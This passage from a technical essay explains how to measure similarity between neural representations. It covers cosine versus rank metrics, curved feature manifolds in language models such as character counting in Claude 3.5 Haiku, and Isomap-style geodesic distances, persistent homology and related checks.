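A researcher can change the measure instead of the vectors. A rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks, so a huge coordinate counts only as the highest rank. Manhattan distance adds absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives large coordinates less weight.

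*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures, including cosine, on 19 text encoders, some small and some with seven billion parameters. The seven datasets contained pairs of sentences that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment (whether one sentence implies the other). Each measure's score was the Spearman correlation between its values and the labels.

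In nine encoders, mostly language models not trained for sentence comparison, a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance. Cosine averaged 0.324 on these, while the rank-based measure scored 0.053 higher and Manhattan distance 0.028 higher. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one dimension, and the best alternatives beat cosine there by 0.148. On the other ten encoders, cosine averaged 0.602, and the best alternative in each test gained only 0.001 on average.

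The gain correlated more strongly with the largest dimension's share of the variance (linear correlation 0.95) than with the average cosine of random pairs (0.69). In E5-large, for example, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, but the largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance, and the model is in the group that gained almost nothing from alternatives. Like the shifted ring, it seems to have a large offset that barely worsens the ranking.

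Parupudi also removed the ten leading principal components from each encoder. On the nine concentrated encoders, this raised cosine's score to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%, which is good evidence that the leading directions cause the problem. Removing the leading components also helped more than switching measures did. On the other ten encoders, it lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because their leading directions carried useful information.

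Rank-based measures and Manhattan distance depend on the choice of axes, so rotating a representation can change their values. They suit models in which individual units have unusually large values, but not comparisons that should treat rotated copies of a representation as the same.

### When length carries information

Discarding length makes sense if length reflects something irrelevant, such as contrast in a study of how neurons represent the angle of an edge. It is a mistake if length encodes a variable of interest. For example, if the cone that Fadanni and colleagues found in a recurrent network had its tip at the origin, length would encode time, so cosine similarity would discard the time and keep only the angle.

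Length can also matter in text search. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained retrieval models with and without dividing vectors by their length. A query's length multiplies every document's score equally, so only the documents' lengths can affect the ranking. When they fine-tuned the retriever Contriever to use document length, its score on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, rose from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100.

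Cosine worked better when the two items had interchangeable roles, as in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This fits Parupudi's results on sentence pairs, where the plain inner product, which keeps both lengths, did worst of all 19 measures. Feng and Watanabe found that including document length made rankings worse if the model had not learned to use it during training.

### Can a learned embedding's angles be arbitrary?

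Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection, that cosine similarities can change even when a model's predictions do not. They study matrix factorisation, a linear recommendation method that gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest from their inner product. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Dividing the item coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user coordinate by 3 would instead give −0.8.

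The regulariser, a penalty on large values during training, determines whether this freedom exists. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, all rescalings score equally well in training. If it applies to the users and the items separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues note that even these unique cosines may not be the best measure of similarity. Their proof covers linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems.

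Bouhsine replies that the distortion comes from training with inner products and then comparing with cosines. Normalising the vectors afterwards does not remove it, but Bouhsine argues that forcing the items to have length one during training rules out rescaling. This holds only if the items are varied enough. For example, rescaling the dimensions could still move items at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 to (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, which also have length one. A third item at (1, 0) would prevent this, because the same rescaling would change its length.

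Language models have a similar freedom at their output, where they take the inner product of the final activation vector with a vector for each possible next token. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that any invertible linear map applied to the activations can be compensated for in the token vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding the same offset to every token vector also leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The model's outputs therefore don't determine the angles between token vectors or the location of their origin.

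Yao and colleagues identify the same freedom in attention, which takes inner products of "query" and "key" vectors. Two models can compute the same function but have different cosines between their keys, because changes to the queries can compensate for changes to the keys. These changes do not alter the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to, so they are no reason to distrust cosines there.

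Another option is to change the inner product. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces x · y with xᵀSy, where S comes from a set of learned feature directions. In the ideal case, this makes those directions exactly perpendicular, so right angles between them are partly a product of the method. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that whitening alone can make directions nearly perpendicular.

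Training produces one particular set of vectors, so the angles between them are still facts about that trained network. But Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether the angles recur across random seeds and training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

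## Cosine similarity as a local ruler for curved features in language models

On the folded ring, cosine similarity fails only at long range. July has a higher cosine similarity to January than February does, but for dates up to three months apart, the similarity falls steadily as the gap grows. Modell and colleagues prove that if cosine similarity tracks the distance between nearby values of a feature, then path lengths along the curve match distances between values, up to a choice of unit. This holds regardless of how cosine similarity behaves at longer range.

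### A feature as a set of values with distances

Many interpretability researchers treat a feature as one direction in activation space. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This works for a property such as being written in Arabic, but a date feature also has to represent which date it is. Modell and colleagues therefore define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, the years of the twentieth century form a line, with distances measured in years. The days of the year form a loop, on which 31 December is one day from 1 January.

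In their model, an activation vector is a sum with one term for each feature present in the input. Each term is a positive number times a unit vector. The number reflects how strongly the feature is present, and the unit vector's direction depends on the feature's value. Cosine similarity suits this model because it compares directions and ignores strength.

Their first hypothesis, continuous correspondence, is that each value has its own direction and that nearby values have nearby directions. Years must then lie along an unbroken curve and dates of the year along a closed loop, and neither may touch itself. The folded ring meets this condition. The merged ring fails because January and July share a point. The plain ring also fails after a shift of (3, 0), because January and July then lie in the same direction from the origin.

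The second hypothesis concerns distance. For any two values z and z′ that are close enough together,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²),

where φ(z) is the unit vector for z, d is the distance between the two values, and g is a smooth function whose slope at zero, g′(0), is negative. The same g must apply everywhere along the feature. There is no condition on pairs that are further apart, so their cosines may level off or even rise.

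### From short chords to path length

The theorem states that a path along the representation is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path through the feature's values. The proof adds up many short straight lines, or chords:

1. Two unit vectors have a squared distance of 2 − 2cos(φ(z), φ(z′)), which for nearby values is 2 − 2g(d²).
2. Since g(0) = 1, this equals −2g′(0)d² plus an error of at most Cd⁴, where C is a bound on the second derivative of g. Taking square roots, the chord differs from √(−2g′(0)) d by at most √C d².
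3. Cut a path of length L into n equal steps. Each chord's error is at most √C (L/n)², so the total error is at most √C L²/n. As n grows, this error vanishes and the sum of the chords approaches the length of the curve.

Because each value has its own direction, every path along the representation corresponds to a path through the values, so the shortest paths match too. This condition fails on the merged ring, where January and July are the same point. The shortest path between them therefore has length zero, even though the ring's cosine, cos 2D, satisfies the second hypothesis and the path through spring has length 2π.

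On the folded ring, the cosine similarity (cos D + 4 cos 2D)/5 is about 1 − 1.7D² for small D, so g′(0) is −1.7 and the constant is √3.4, or about 1.84. January and July are π radians apart, which gives a path of 5.79 on the unit sphere. Multiplying by the ring's radius of √5 gives 12.95, the correct geodesic distance. A single chord from January to July is only 0.89 long on the unit sphere. Six monthly chords add up to 5.54, which is 4% too short, and twelve half-monthly chords are 1% too short.

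The result also holds with the constant third coordinate that raised the cosine between opposite months on the plain ring to 0.8. That coordinate shrinks all path lengths by the same factor, √10, so their proportions remain correct.

However, the fit depends heavily on the choice of d. Any smooth curve has some scale on which path lengths match distances between values, because we can label each point by its distance along the curve. A good fit is therefore informative only if the scale is simple or there was a reason to expect that scale.

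### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features: years, dates and colours. For the year feature, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and isolated the part that represents the year with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few learned directions. For dates and colours, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector.

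They estimated path lengths by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. Ordering the years by path length from 1900 gave a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the true order, so about 98.5% of pairs of years were in the correct order.

Recent years were further apart than early ones, so the spacing did not match the calendar. Modell and colleagues then tried the scale log(2019 − year), which counts back from GPT-2's release.

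| Feature | Scale | Fit between path length and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Equal spacing | No regular linear relationship |
| Years | log(2019 − year) | Pearson correlation 0.99 |
| Dates | Days around a loop | Pearson correlation 0.97 |
| Colours | Hue around a circle | Weaker support |

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and half of the curve's length comes after 1970. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the order alone could not show which scale fits better. Because the logarithmic scale was introduced only after equal spacing had failed, the 0.99 is better evidence of how GPT-2 spaces the years than evidence that the theory can predict the spacing.

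For dates, path length measured in short steps fitted the calendar well, but the cosines between distant dates did not follow the number of days between them. Using a single cosine for each pair of dates would have missed the calendar structure.

The results for dates and colours also depend on projecting the 3,072-dimensional embeddings onto their first few principal components. Modell and colleagues found that simple scales fitted only after this step. They doubt that the remaining components are mostly noise, because these often have clear structure of their own. They attribute that structure to aspects of meaning that a calendar or colour wheel leaves out. For example, Christmas Day and 4 July are both holidays, a similarity that the number of days between them doesn't reflect.

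Estimated path lengths are fragile too. A single false link across a fold (a short circuit) can cause an enormous error, and Modell and colleagues report that researchers often have to prune links by hand. If researchers prune with a particular shape in mind, they may impose that shape on the result.

A fairer test compares several scales. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) specified the distances that each candidate shape implies, such as a line, a circle or a set of equidistant clusters. They found the linear projection of the activations that best reproduced those distances and scored it on new examples. Across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, a circle usually scored best for dates when the prompt asked which of three people had done something first. When the prompt asked who was born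 in a certain season, clusters scored best, although the sentences containing the dates had the same form. The right metric for a feature can therefore depend on the task.

A logarithmic scale fit durations best, but Tiblias and colleagues warn that the duration labels were also logarithmically spaced. Competing shapes had such similar scores that ranking them required repeated resampling.

There is some evidence that path lengths reflect a model's behavior better than straight-line distances do. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared distances between Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the months of the year with distances along the curve of the model's output probabilities. Path lengths correlated with the output distances at 0.89, and straight-line distances at 0.53. Other features bend too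 little for the choice of distance to matter much. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found some curvature in how models represent emotions, but not enough to make Euclidean distance ineffective.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines one curved feature in much more detail, by studying how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts. To predict a line break, it has to work out how many characters have passed since the last one, then compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

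The researchers wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve in these six dimensions, which resembles a helix in the first three. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

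A linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to the activations, explained 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). The counts could still lie along a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, height is a perfect linear readout of the step number, but it ignores the turns. Steps a full turn apart may be closer in a straight line than steps half a turn apart.

A linear probe can recover a value even if no single axis of the representation rises steadily with it. Karkada and colleagues prove that when a representation consists of waves of different frequencies, a linear probe can add them up to approximate a straight slope, as a Fourier series does. The probe's error shrinks as it has more waves to use.

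Cosine similarity reveals the turns. Gurnee and colleagues found that each count's vector has a high cosine with those of neighbouring counts, a negative cosine with those somewhat further away, and a positive cosine again with those further still. They call this ringing, a signal-processing term for the oscillations that follow a sharp peak.

### Why the similarity rises again

Ringing arises when a highly curved loop has to fit into too few dimensions. Suppose each month should have a cosine of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other nine months. Any similarity that depends only on the separation D around a loop is a constant plus multiples of cos D, cos 2D, cos 3D and so on. This pattern needs the constant, which takes up one dimension, and the terms from cos D to cos 5D, which take up two each, for a total of eleven dimensions.

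With only five dimensions available, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two slowest waves, which have the largest weights. After rescaling the vectors to length one, their cosine similarity is

(2 + 3.73 cos D + 3 cos 2D)/8.73.

| Months apart | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 |
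| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |

The similarity stays flat at zero only if fast waves cancel the slow ones. Without the fast waves, it dips below zero and comes back up. This makes July more similar to January than April is, although in the desired pattern they were equally similar to it. February and December are still January's nearest neighbours by a wide margin, so the loop has not folded and cosine still works as a local ruler.

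Gurnee and colleagues showed the same effect by projecting a larger loop from 150 dimensions to five. They also produced ringing in a simulation where 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest. Narrowing the range of attraction made the loop more curved and the ringing stronger. In three dimensions, the points settled into a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years. In Claude, the ringing grew stronger over the first few layers as the model's estimate of the count became more precise.

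Compression can make the cosine between two counts negative even if they are not opposites in any sense, or positive even if they are distant and share no meaning. The narrowly tuned neural codes discussed earlier have enough dimensions for distant stimuli to be equally far apart. Compressing such a code into fewer dimensions makes the cosine between distant stimuli rise and fall with their separation instead of staying level.

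### The similarity that an attention head computes

To detect the end of a line, Claude has to compare two curves, one for the current count and one for the line width, which it represents at the newline token. In the residual stream, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25, so by this measure the two quantities are barely related.

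But an attention head does not compute this cosine. It multiplies the current token's vector x by a query matrix W_Q and an earlier token's vector y by a key matrix W_K, then takes the inner product of the results:

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y.

Gurnee and colleagues passed the count and width vectors through the matrices of one such head. The highest cosines rose to almost 1 and now occurred where the width was slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

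Two rings can reproduce this effect. Put the counts at (cos t, sin t, 0, 0) and the widths at (0, 0, cos u, sin u). The rings lie in perpendicular planes, so every cosine between a count and a width is zero. Now let the query matrix keep the first two coordinates, and let the key matrix keep the last two and turn them back by 30°. The head's score is

cos(t + 30° − u),

which reaches 1 when the width is 30° ahead of the count. This requires at least two dimensions. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking at a match.

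Claude uses several of these heads, each with a different offset. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but together the heads cover the whole range. How similar two vectors are therefore depends on which head takes them as input, and their raw cosine similarity may not match the similarity for any of the heads.

Even the value near 1 could differ without changing what the head does because, as Yao and colleagues found, queries and keys can vary while their inner products stay the same. The head's behavior determines only these inner products, and therefore the offset at which they peak.

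Vectors can also be easy to compare because they are nearly perpendicular. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each combination therefore has its own position in the sum of the two vectors, and a flat boundary separates words that fit on the line from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, it ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

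Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also represents related steps with low cosines between them. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" with temperatures in Celsius. The step from icy to boiling water should correspond to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, but such pairs had an average cosine of only 0.07. The researchers then computed the cosines between steps within each domain, and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two sets, against an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled. A query–key map could in principle align two such arrangements, but Cowley and colleagues did not show that Gemma does this.

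### Why features curve

Modell and colleagues suggest that networks represent single-number quantities, such as years or character counts, on curves rather than straight lines because later layers can then read more functions of the value linearly. On a straight line, any linear readout rises or falls steadily, so none can peak in the 1980s. On the curve (z, z²), the readout 2cz − z² peaks at z = c for any c. Their construction uses p + 2 dimensions to make all polynomials up to degree p readable from unit vectors.

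Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for such functions in Llama 2 7B, using about 29,500 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The method finds the functions of the release date that a linear readout predicts best. One was close to the year, and others roughly separated the decades. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, the readouts explained only 34% to 44% of their variance on new examples.

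Gurnee and colleagues emphasise resolution instead. The vectors for adjacent counts must be far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite noise. With 150 counts along a straight ray, the largest would need a vector many times as long as the smallest. The model's normalisation steps make this worse by discarding most of the information in a vector's length. If only directions remain, a straight line spans an angle of at most 180°, whereas a curve that keeps turning into new dimensions can be much longer.

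The folded ring distinguishes neighbouring months better than the plain ring, but it brings January and July closer together. If we scale the vectors of both rings to length one, adjacent months are 0.92 apart on the folded ring and 0.52 apart on the plain ring, while January and July are 0.89 apart on the folded ring and 2 apart on the plain ring.

The two explanations are compatible, since the dimensions that separate neighbouring values also make more functions of those values readable. Cowley and colleagues propose that a domain may also have to bend to match the shapes of several related domains at once. They have shown that shapes match across domains, but not that this causes the bending.

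All these explanations assume that the curvature is useful, but it may not always be. Karkada and colleagues showed that word co-occurrence alone can produce similar curves. In their theory, the slowest waves produce the circles seen in two-dimensional plots, and faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. This would explain why the months in Mistral 7B look like a circle from above but, as Modell and colleagues found, weave up and down in the third dimension. The circle of months survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry information about the season. A language model's curved representation of the months could therefore first arise from patterns in its training text, whether or not the model uses the curvature.

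The character count is stronger evidence that curvature is useful. The tokens don't include a count of the characters so far, so Claude has to construct this curve rather than get it directly from word co-occurrence. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of several attention heads in the first layer writes an output that lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Heads in the next layer use this first estimate of the count to produce a sharper and more curved one.

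## Geodesic distance: measuring along the manifold

Adding up short steps, as Modell and colleagues did for years and dates, estimates geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold. If a path γ(t) leaves x at t = 0 and reaches y at t = 1, its length is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖ dt,

and the geodesic distance is the smallest length that any such path can have. For the rings of months, the formula for the curve gives the answer directly. A researcher with a set of activation vectors has no formula, so the path has to go through the points themselves.

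### The Isomap recipe

Isomap, a method introduced in 2000, estimates geodesic distances in three steps:

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours in activation space, either the k nearest or all those within some distance ε.
2. Give each link a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends.
3. For every pair of points, find the route along the links with the smallest total length.

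Isomap then places the points in a flat space so that straight-line distances match the path lengths as closely as possible. The match is often imperfect. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (Trosset and Büyükbaş, 2020) compares the problem to drawing the globe on paper, which always distorts some distances. Researchers can compare representations without this step by using the path lengths directly, for instance by correlating the tables of path lengths from two brains.

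### When the estimates converge

As the number of points grows, the path lengths approach the true geodesic distances, provided that the links suit the manifold in three respects.

The links must be short compared with the radius of the manifold's tightest bend, because a straight link is shorter than the curved path it replaces. If that radius is r, a link across a stretch of length ℓ is too short by a fraction of at most about ℓ²/(24r²). *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation* (2017) gives a bound of the same form for curved surfaces. The folded ring has r = 17/√65, or about 2.11, which accounts for the 4% error in its monthly chords. A link a sixth as long is only 0.1% too short.

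The spacing between points must also be small compared with the length of the links, or the routes will zigzag. On a square grid where each point is linked to its four nearest neighbours, the route between diagonally opposite corners is 41% too long, however fine the grid is. Linking each point to its eight nearest neighbours reduces the worst error to 8%.

Finally, the links must be shorter than the gap between folds. The usual measure of this gap is the minimum branch separation, s₀. Any two points less than s₀ apart in a straight line are at most πr apart along the manifold. On the folded ring, s₀ is 2.00, the distance from January to July.

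Trosset and Büyükbaş re-examined Isomap's original convergence proof and concluded that path lengths converge to geodesic distances even if the manifold isn't convex, contrary to what many Isomap users have believed. The manifold can have holes or notches because a shortest path can bend around them.

### The folded ring with many points and with few

The true distance from January to July along the folded ring is π√17, or about 12.95. If we sample the ring at 360 evenly spaced dates and link each to its ten nearest neighbours, five on each side, the longest links are 0.36, far below the gap of 2.00. If we sample only the twelve months and link each to its three nearest neighbours, January is linked to February, December and July, and the link to July crosses the gap.

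| Months apart | True distance | 360 points, 10 neighbours | 12 months, 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 6.47 | 6.20 |
| 4 | 8.64 | 8.62 | 6.13 |
| 5 | 10.79 | 10.78 | 4.07 |
| 6 | 12.95 | 12.94 | 2.00 |

The twelve-month distance estimates are nearly correct for months up to three apart. For months farther apart, the shortest route jumps across the fold. The route from January to June, for example, goes to July and then back one month. Changing the number of neighbours can't fix this, because July is January's nearest neighbour and is included however many neighbours we choose.

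Adding more points fixes this. With a point added at the middle of each month, adjacent points are within 1.07 of each other, and the graph gives a January-to-July distance of 12.81 when each point is connected to two neighbours. With three neighbours, the distance is 2.00 again. The 360-point graph works over a much wider range of neighbour counts. It still gives 12.49 with 56 neighbours, but the 57th neighbour is on the other side of the fold, and including it drops the estimate to 2.00.

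No amount of sampling helps on the merged ring, where January and July are the same point.

### Finding short circuits

*Topological Stability* (2019) warns that a single short circuit (a false link across a fold) can alter many of the estimated distances. Adding one false link between January and July to the 360-point graph reduces the distance between February and August from 12.9 to 6.3, and the distance between March and September to 10.6. Of the six pairs of opposite months, only April and October are as far apart as before.

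The simplest check is to vary k. Gradual changes in the distances are reassuring, while a sudden drop as k increases suggests that a new link has crossed a fold. Another check is to recompute the distances on random subsets of the points. Distances that depend on one false link will jump when a subset leaves out a point at either end of that link.

Researchers also inspect the longest links, but Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024) point out in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* that false links are not always longer than true ones. In the twelve-month graph, the false links are the shortest.

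A better test is to remove a suspicious link and measure the path between its ends again. If the link was true, a short detour should remain. However, false links often come in groups, and removing them one at a time then fails because the others still provide a short detour. In the twelve-month graph, removing the false link from January to July leaves a detour of 6.13 through February and August, which is close to the detour of 6.07 through July and August that remains after removing the true link from January to February. The estimate rises to 12.40, the distance the long way round, only when all six false links are removed at once.

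Saidi and colleagues therefore choose a set of suspects first. For each link, they compute a quantity called Ollivier–Ricci curvature,

κ = 1 − W,

where W is the average number of links that it takes to move the other neighbours of one end onto the other neighbours of the other end, using the cheapest pairing. Two ends of a true link share many neighbours, so W is small. The ends of a false link have neighbours in different places, and moving between them usually means going to the link, across it and away again, which takes three steps. In the 360-point graph, a single false link between January and July has κ = −2, the lowest possible value, while the true links range from −0.22 to 0.67.

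Saidi and colleagues' algorithm removes all links with a curvature close to −1 or below, then measures the remaining path between the ends of each removed link. It restores the link unless that path is long. They prove that false links have a curvature of −1 or less as noise approaches zero, and they report better results than other pruning methods.

The method still depends on dense sampling. In the twelve-month graph, the false links have a curvature of 0 and the true links have a curvature of −1, so the method would flag the true links instead of the false ones.

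### Noise in many dimensions

Noise thickens the manifold, which narrows the gap between folds. *Learning 1-Dimensional Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs* (2020) shows that a thickened curve does not touch itself if noise moves each point by less than a third of s₀. For the folded ring, this limit is 0.67. If each unit in a layer of 1,000 has noise with standard deviation 0.1, the typical displacement is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, which exceeds this limit.

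Such noise may leave the choice of neighbours mostly intact, because it lengthens all distances by similar amounts. But even identical points appear about 4.5 apart at this noise level, so every link would have a similar length, and a path's length would mostly depend on how many links it has.

Averaging 100 measurements of each point reduces the displacement to 0.32, which is within the limit. A link with a true length of 0.36 would still measure about 0.57. Cross-validation removes this bias from squared distances, but some of its estimates are negative, and shortest-path algorithms generally need links with positive lengths.

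### Distances that use many routes

A shortest path depends on a few links, so one false link can change it completely. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, recommend two distances that use all the routes through the graph.

Diffusion distance compares two random walks. A walker starts at point i and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link, and a second walker does the same from point j. If p_t(i, m) is the probability that the first walker is at point m after t steps, then

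d_t(i, j)² = V Σₘ [p_t(i, m) − p_t(j, m)]² / dₘ,

where dₘ is the number of links at m and V is the sum of these numbers over all points. The distance is small if both walkers tend to end up in the same places.

Effective resistance is the electrical resistance between two points, i and j, when every link in the graph is a one-ohm resistor. Each additional route between the points lowers it. It also equals the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from i to j and back, divided by twice the number of links in the graph. In large graphs, it approaches 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of links at point i, whatever the shape of the manifold. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version that subtracts these two terms and makes some smaller adjustments.

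On the 360-point folded ring with ten neighbours, the uncorrected resistance between opposite points is about 1.8 ohms. Adding one false link from January to July lowers the resistance between February and August by about a quarter, to 1.3 ohms, but halves the path length between them. The resistance between January and July falls further, to about 0.6 ohms. Using many routes therefore reduces the error from a false link but doesn't eliminate it.

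Resistance also does not measure length. Points three months apart on this ring have a resistance of about 1.4, more than three-quarters of the value for points six months apart, although they are half as far apart. Because every link counts equally, the result also depends on how densely each part of the manifold was sampled. These distances are better for studying how a manifold is connected than for measuring how far apart two inputs are.

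### Persistent homology

Persistent homology tests whether a manifold contains a loop. It links all points closer than some threshold, fills in each triangle whose three sides are present, and gradually raises the threshold. A loop appears when links close around a hole and disappears when triangles fill the hole. The difference between these two thresholds is the loop's persistence. For the twelve months on the plain ring, a loop appears at 0.52, when adjacent months link up, and disappears at 1.73, when triangles joining months four apart cover the centre.

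The number of loops detected depends on which distance sets the threshold. With straight-line distances between 360 points, the folded ring appears to have two loops. The first is the true loop through the whole year, which is born at 0.07. At 2.00, links across the fold create a second loop, which runs from January to July and straight back. Going through the whole year is now equivalent to going round this second loop twice. The standard calculation counts loops modulo 2, so it treats the first loop as filled, and that loop dies. The second lasts until about 3.7, so the two have similar persistence. With path lengths from the ten-neighbour graph, there is one loop, which lasts from 0.07 to about 8.6.

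In *Geodesic-based distance reveals non-linear topological features in neural activity*, Beshkov and Tiesinga describe strongly curved manifolds on which persistent homology fails when it uses Euclidean distance. They modelled a circular manifold to show how the choice of distance affects the result, and they propose using geodesic distance instead.

Path lengths are less reliable when noise affects many dimensions. Damrich and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise to every coordinate. They scored each distance by the difference in persistence between the two most persistent loops, divided by the larger persistence. All the distances revealed the circle at very low noise. The score for Euclidean distance reached zero when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2 per coordinate, and path lengths did only slightly better. Diffusion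 distance and effective resistance still revealed the circle.

They also did well on six single-cell gene-expression datasets for which biologists already knew how many cycles to expect. But the benchmark used the best settings for each method, and a researcher who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose settings that way. Some highly persistent loops found in the cell data were also probably wrong. On a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), diffusion distance did poorly with 1,000 points and improved with denser sampling.

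### Motor and visual cortex

In the reaching data from motor cortex, Grant and colleagues found that PCA gave no clear number of dimensions, because the variance declined gradually from one component to the next. Isomap gave two dominant dimensions, and its flat map grouped the reaches by target, with the groups arranged to match the targets' positions.

A growing difference between path length and straight-line distance can be evidence that a manifold is curved, but it needs a control. A path through scattered points is nearly always longer than a straight line, even on a flat manifold. Building a graph in the same way from a flat cloud with the same noise and number of points would show how much of the difference comes from curvature.

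Some neural loops don't require geodesic distance. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods on recordings from the hippocampus of a mouse running around a circular track. PCA recovered the track about as well as Isomap.

The case for path lengths is clearer in visual cortex. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of tens of thousands of neurons in mice that saw images at random rotations. They averaged the responses within 126 narrow ranges of angle and linked each average to its four nearest neighbours, adding more neighbours only where needed to keep the graph connected. To judge which loops were real, they compared each loop's persistence with the largest value they obtained after shuffling every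 neuron's responses.

With path lengths, the analysis found a single circle for every kind of image, except in one recording with low-contrast stripes, where it found two. With Euclidean distance, most recordings seemed to have three or more loops. Finding the circle reliably required about 1,000 neurons and more than 60 angles. Beshkov and colleagues note that an earlier study of mouse visual areas, which found many complicated shapes, used only eight directions.

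Neural responses can form a circle even when different angles share the same position on it. Some neurons respond equally to stripes that differ by 180°, and Beshkov and colleagues found that a group of these neurons also produced a circle. The circle remained when they kept only half of the angles, which means that the full set went round it twice. This is the merged ring, and counting loops cannot distinguish it from the plain one.

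The graph could also create apparent structure, so a control with shuffled data is useful. *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* (Xia, Marks and colleagues, 2021) applied Isomap to visual cortex activity from mice that watched a repeating 30-second film over several weeks. The activity formed a ring, and position on the ring tracked the time in the film. After the researchers shifted each neuron's response by a random amount on every trial, the trials no longer lined up on a ring.

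### Personas in language models

Language models can take on personas, such as a cautious doctor or a character from a novel. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether path lengths between persona representations predict how similarly the personas behave. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, asked each persona 40 questions, and averaged the activations at the end of its answers. They then subtracted the average for the same model without a persona.

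They also rescale the links in the graph. Around each persona, they divide differences in each direction by how much its neighbours vary in that direction, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one of the same size. The length of a path is the sum of its rescaled links.

For the behavioural score, the personas answered 150 further questions about what they would do in particular situations. Each test compared an anchor persona with one that behaved very similarly and one that behaved very differently. A distance measure scored a point if it placed the similar persona closer to the anchor than the different one, so guessing would give 50%.

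| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled (Mahalanobis) | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Path length, not rescaled (Isomap) | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Path length, rescaled | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

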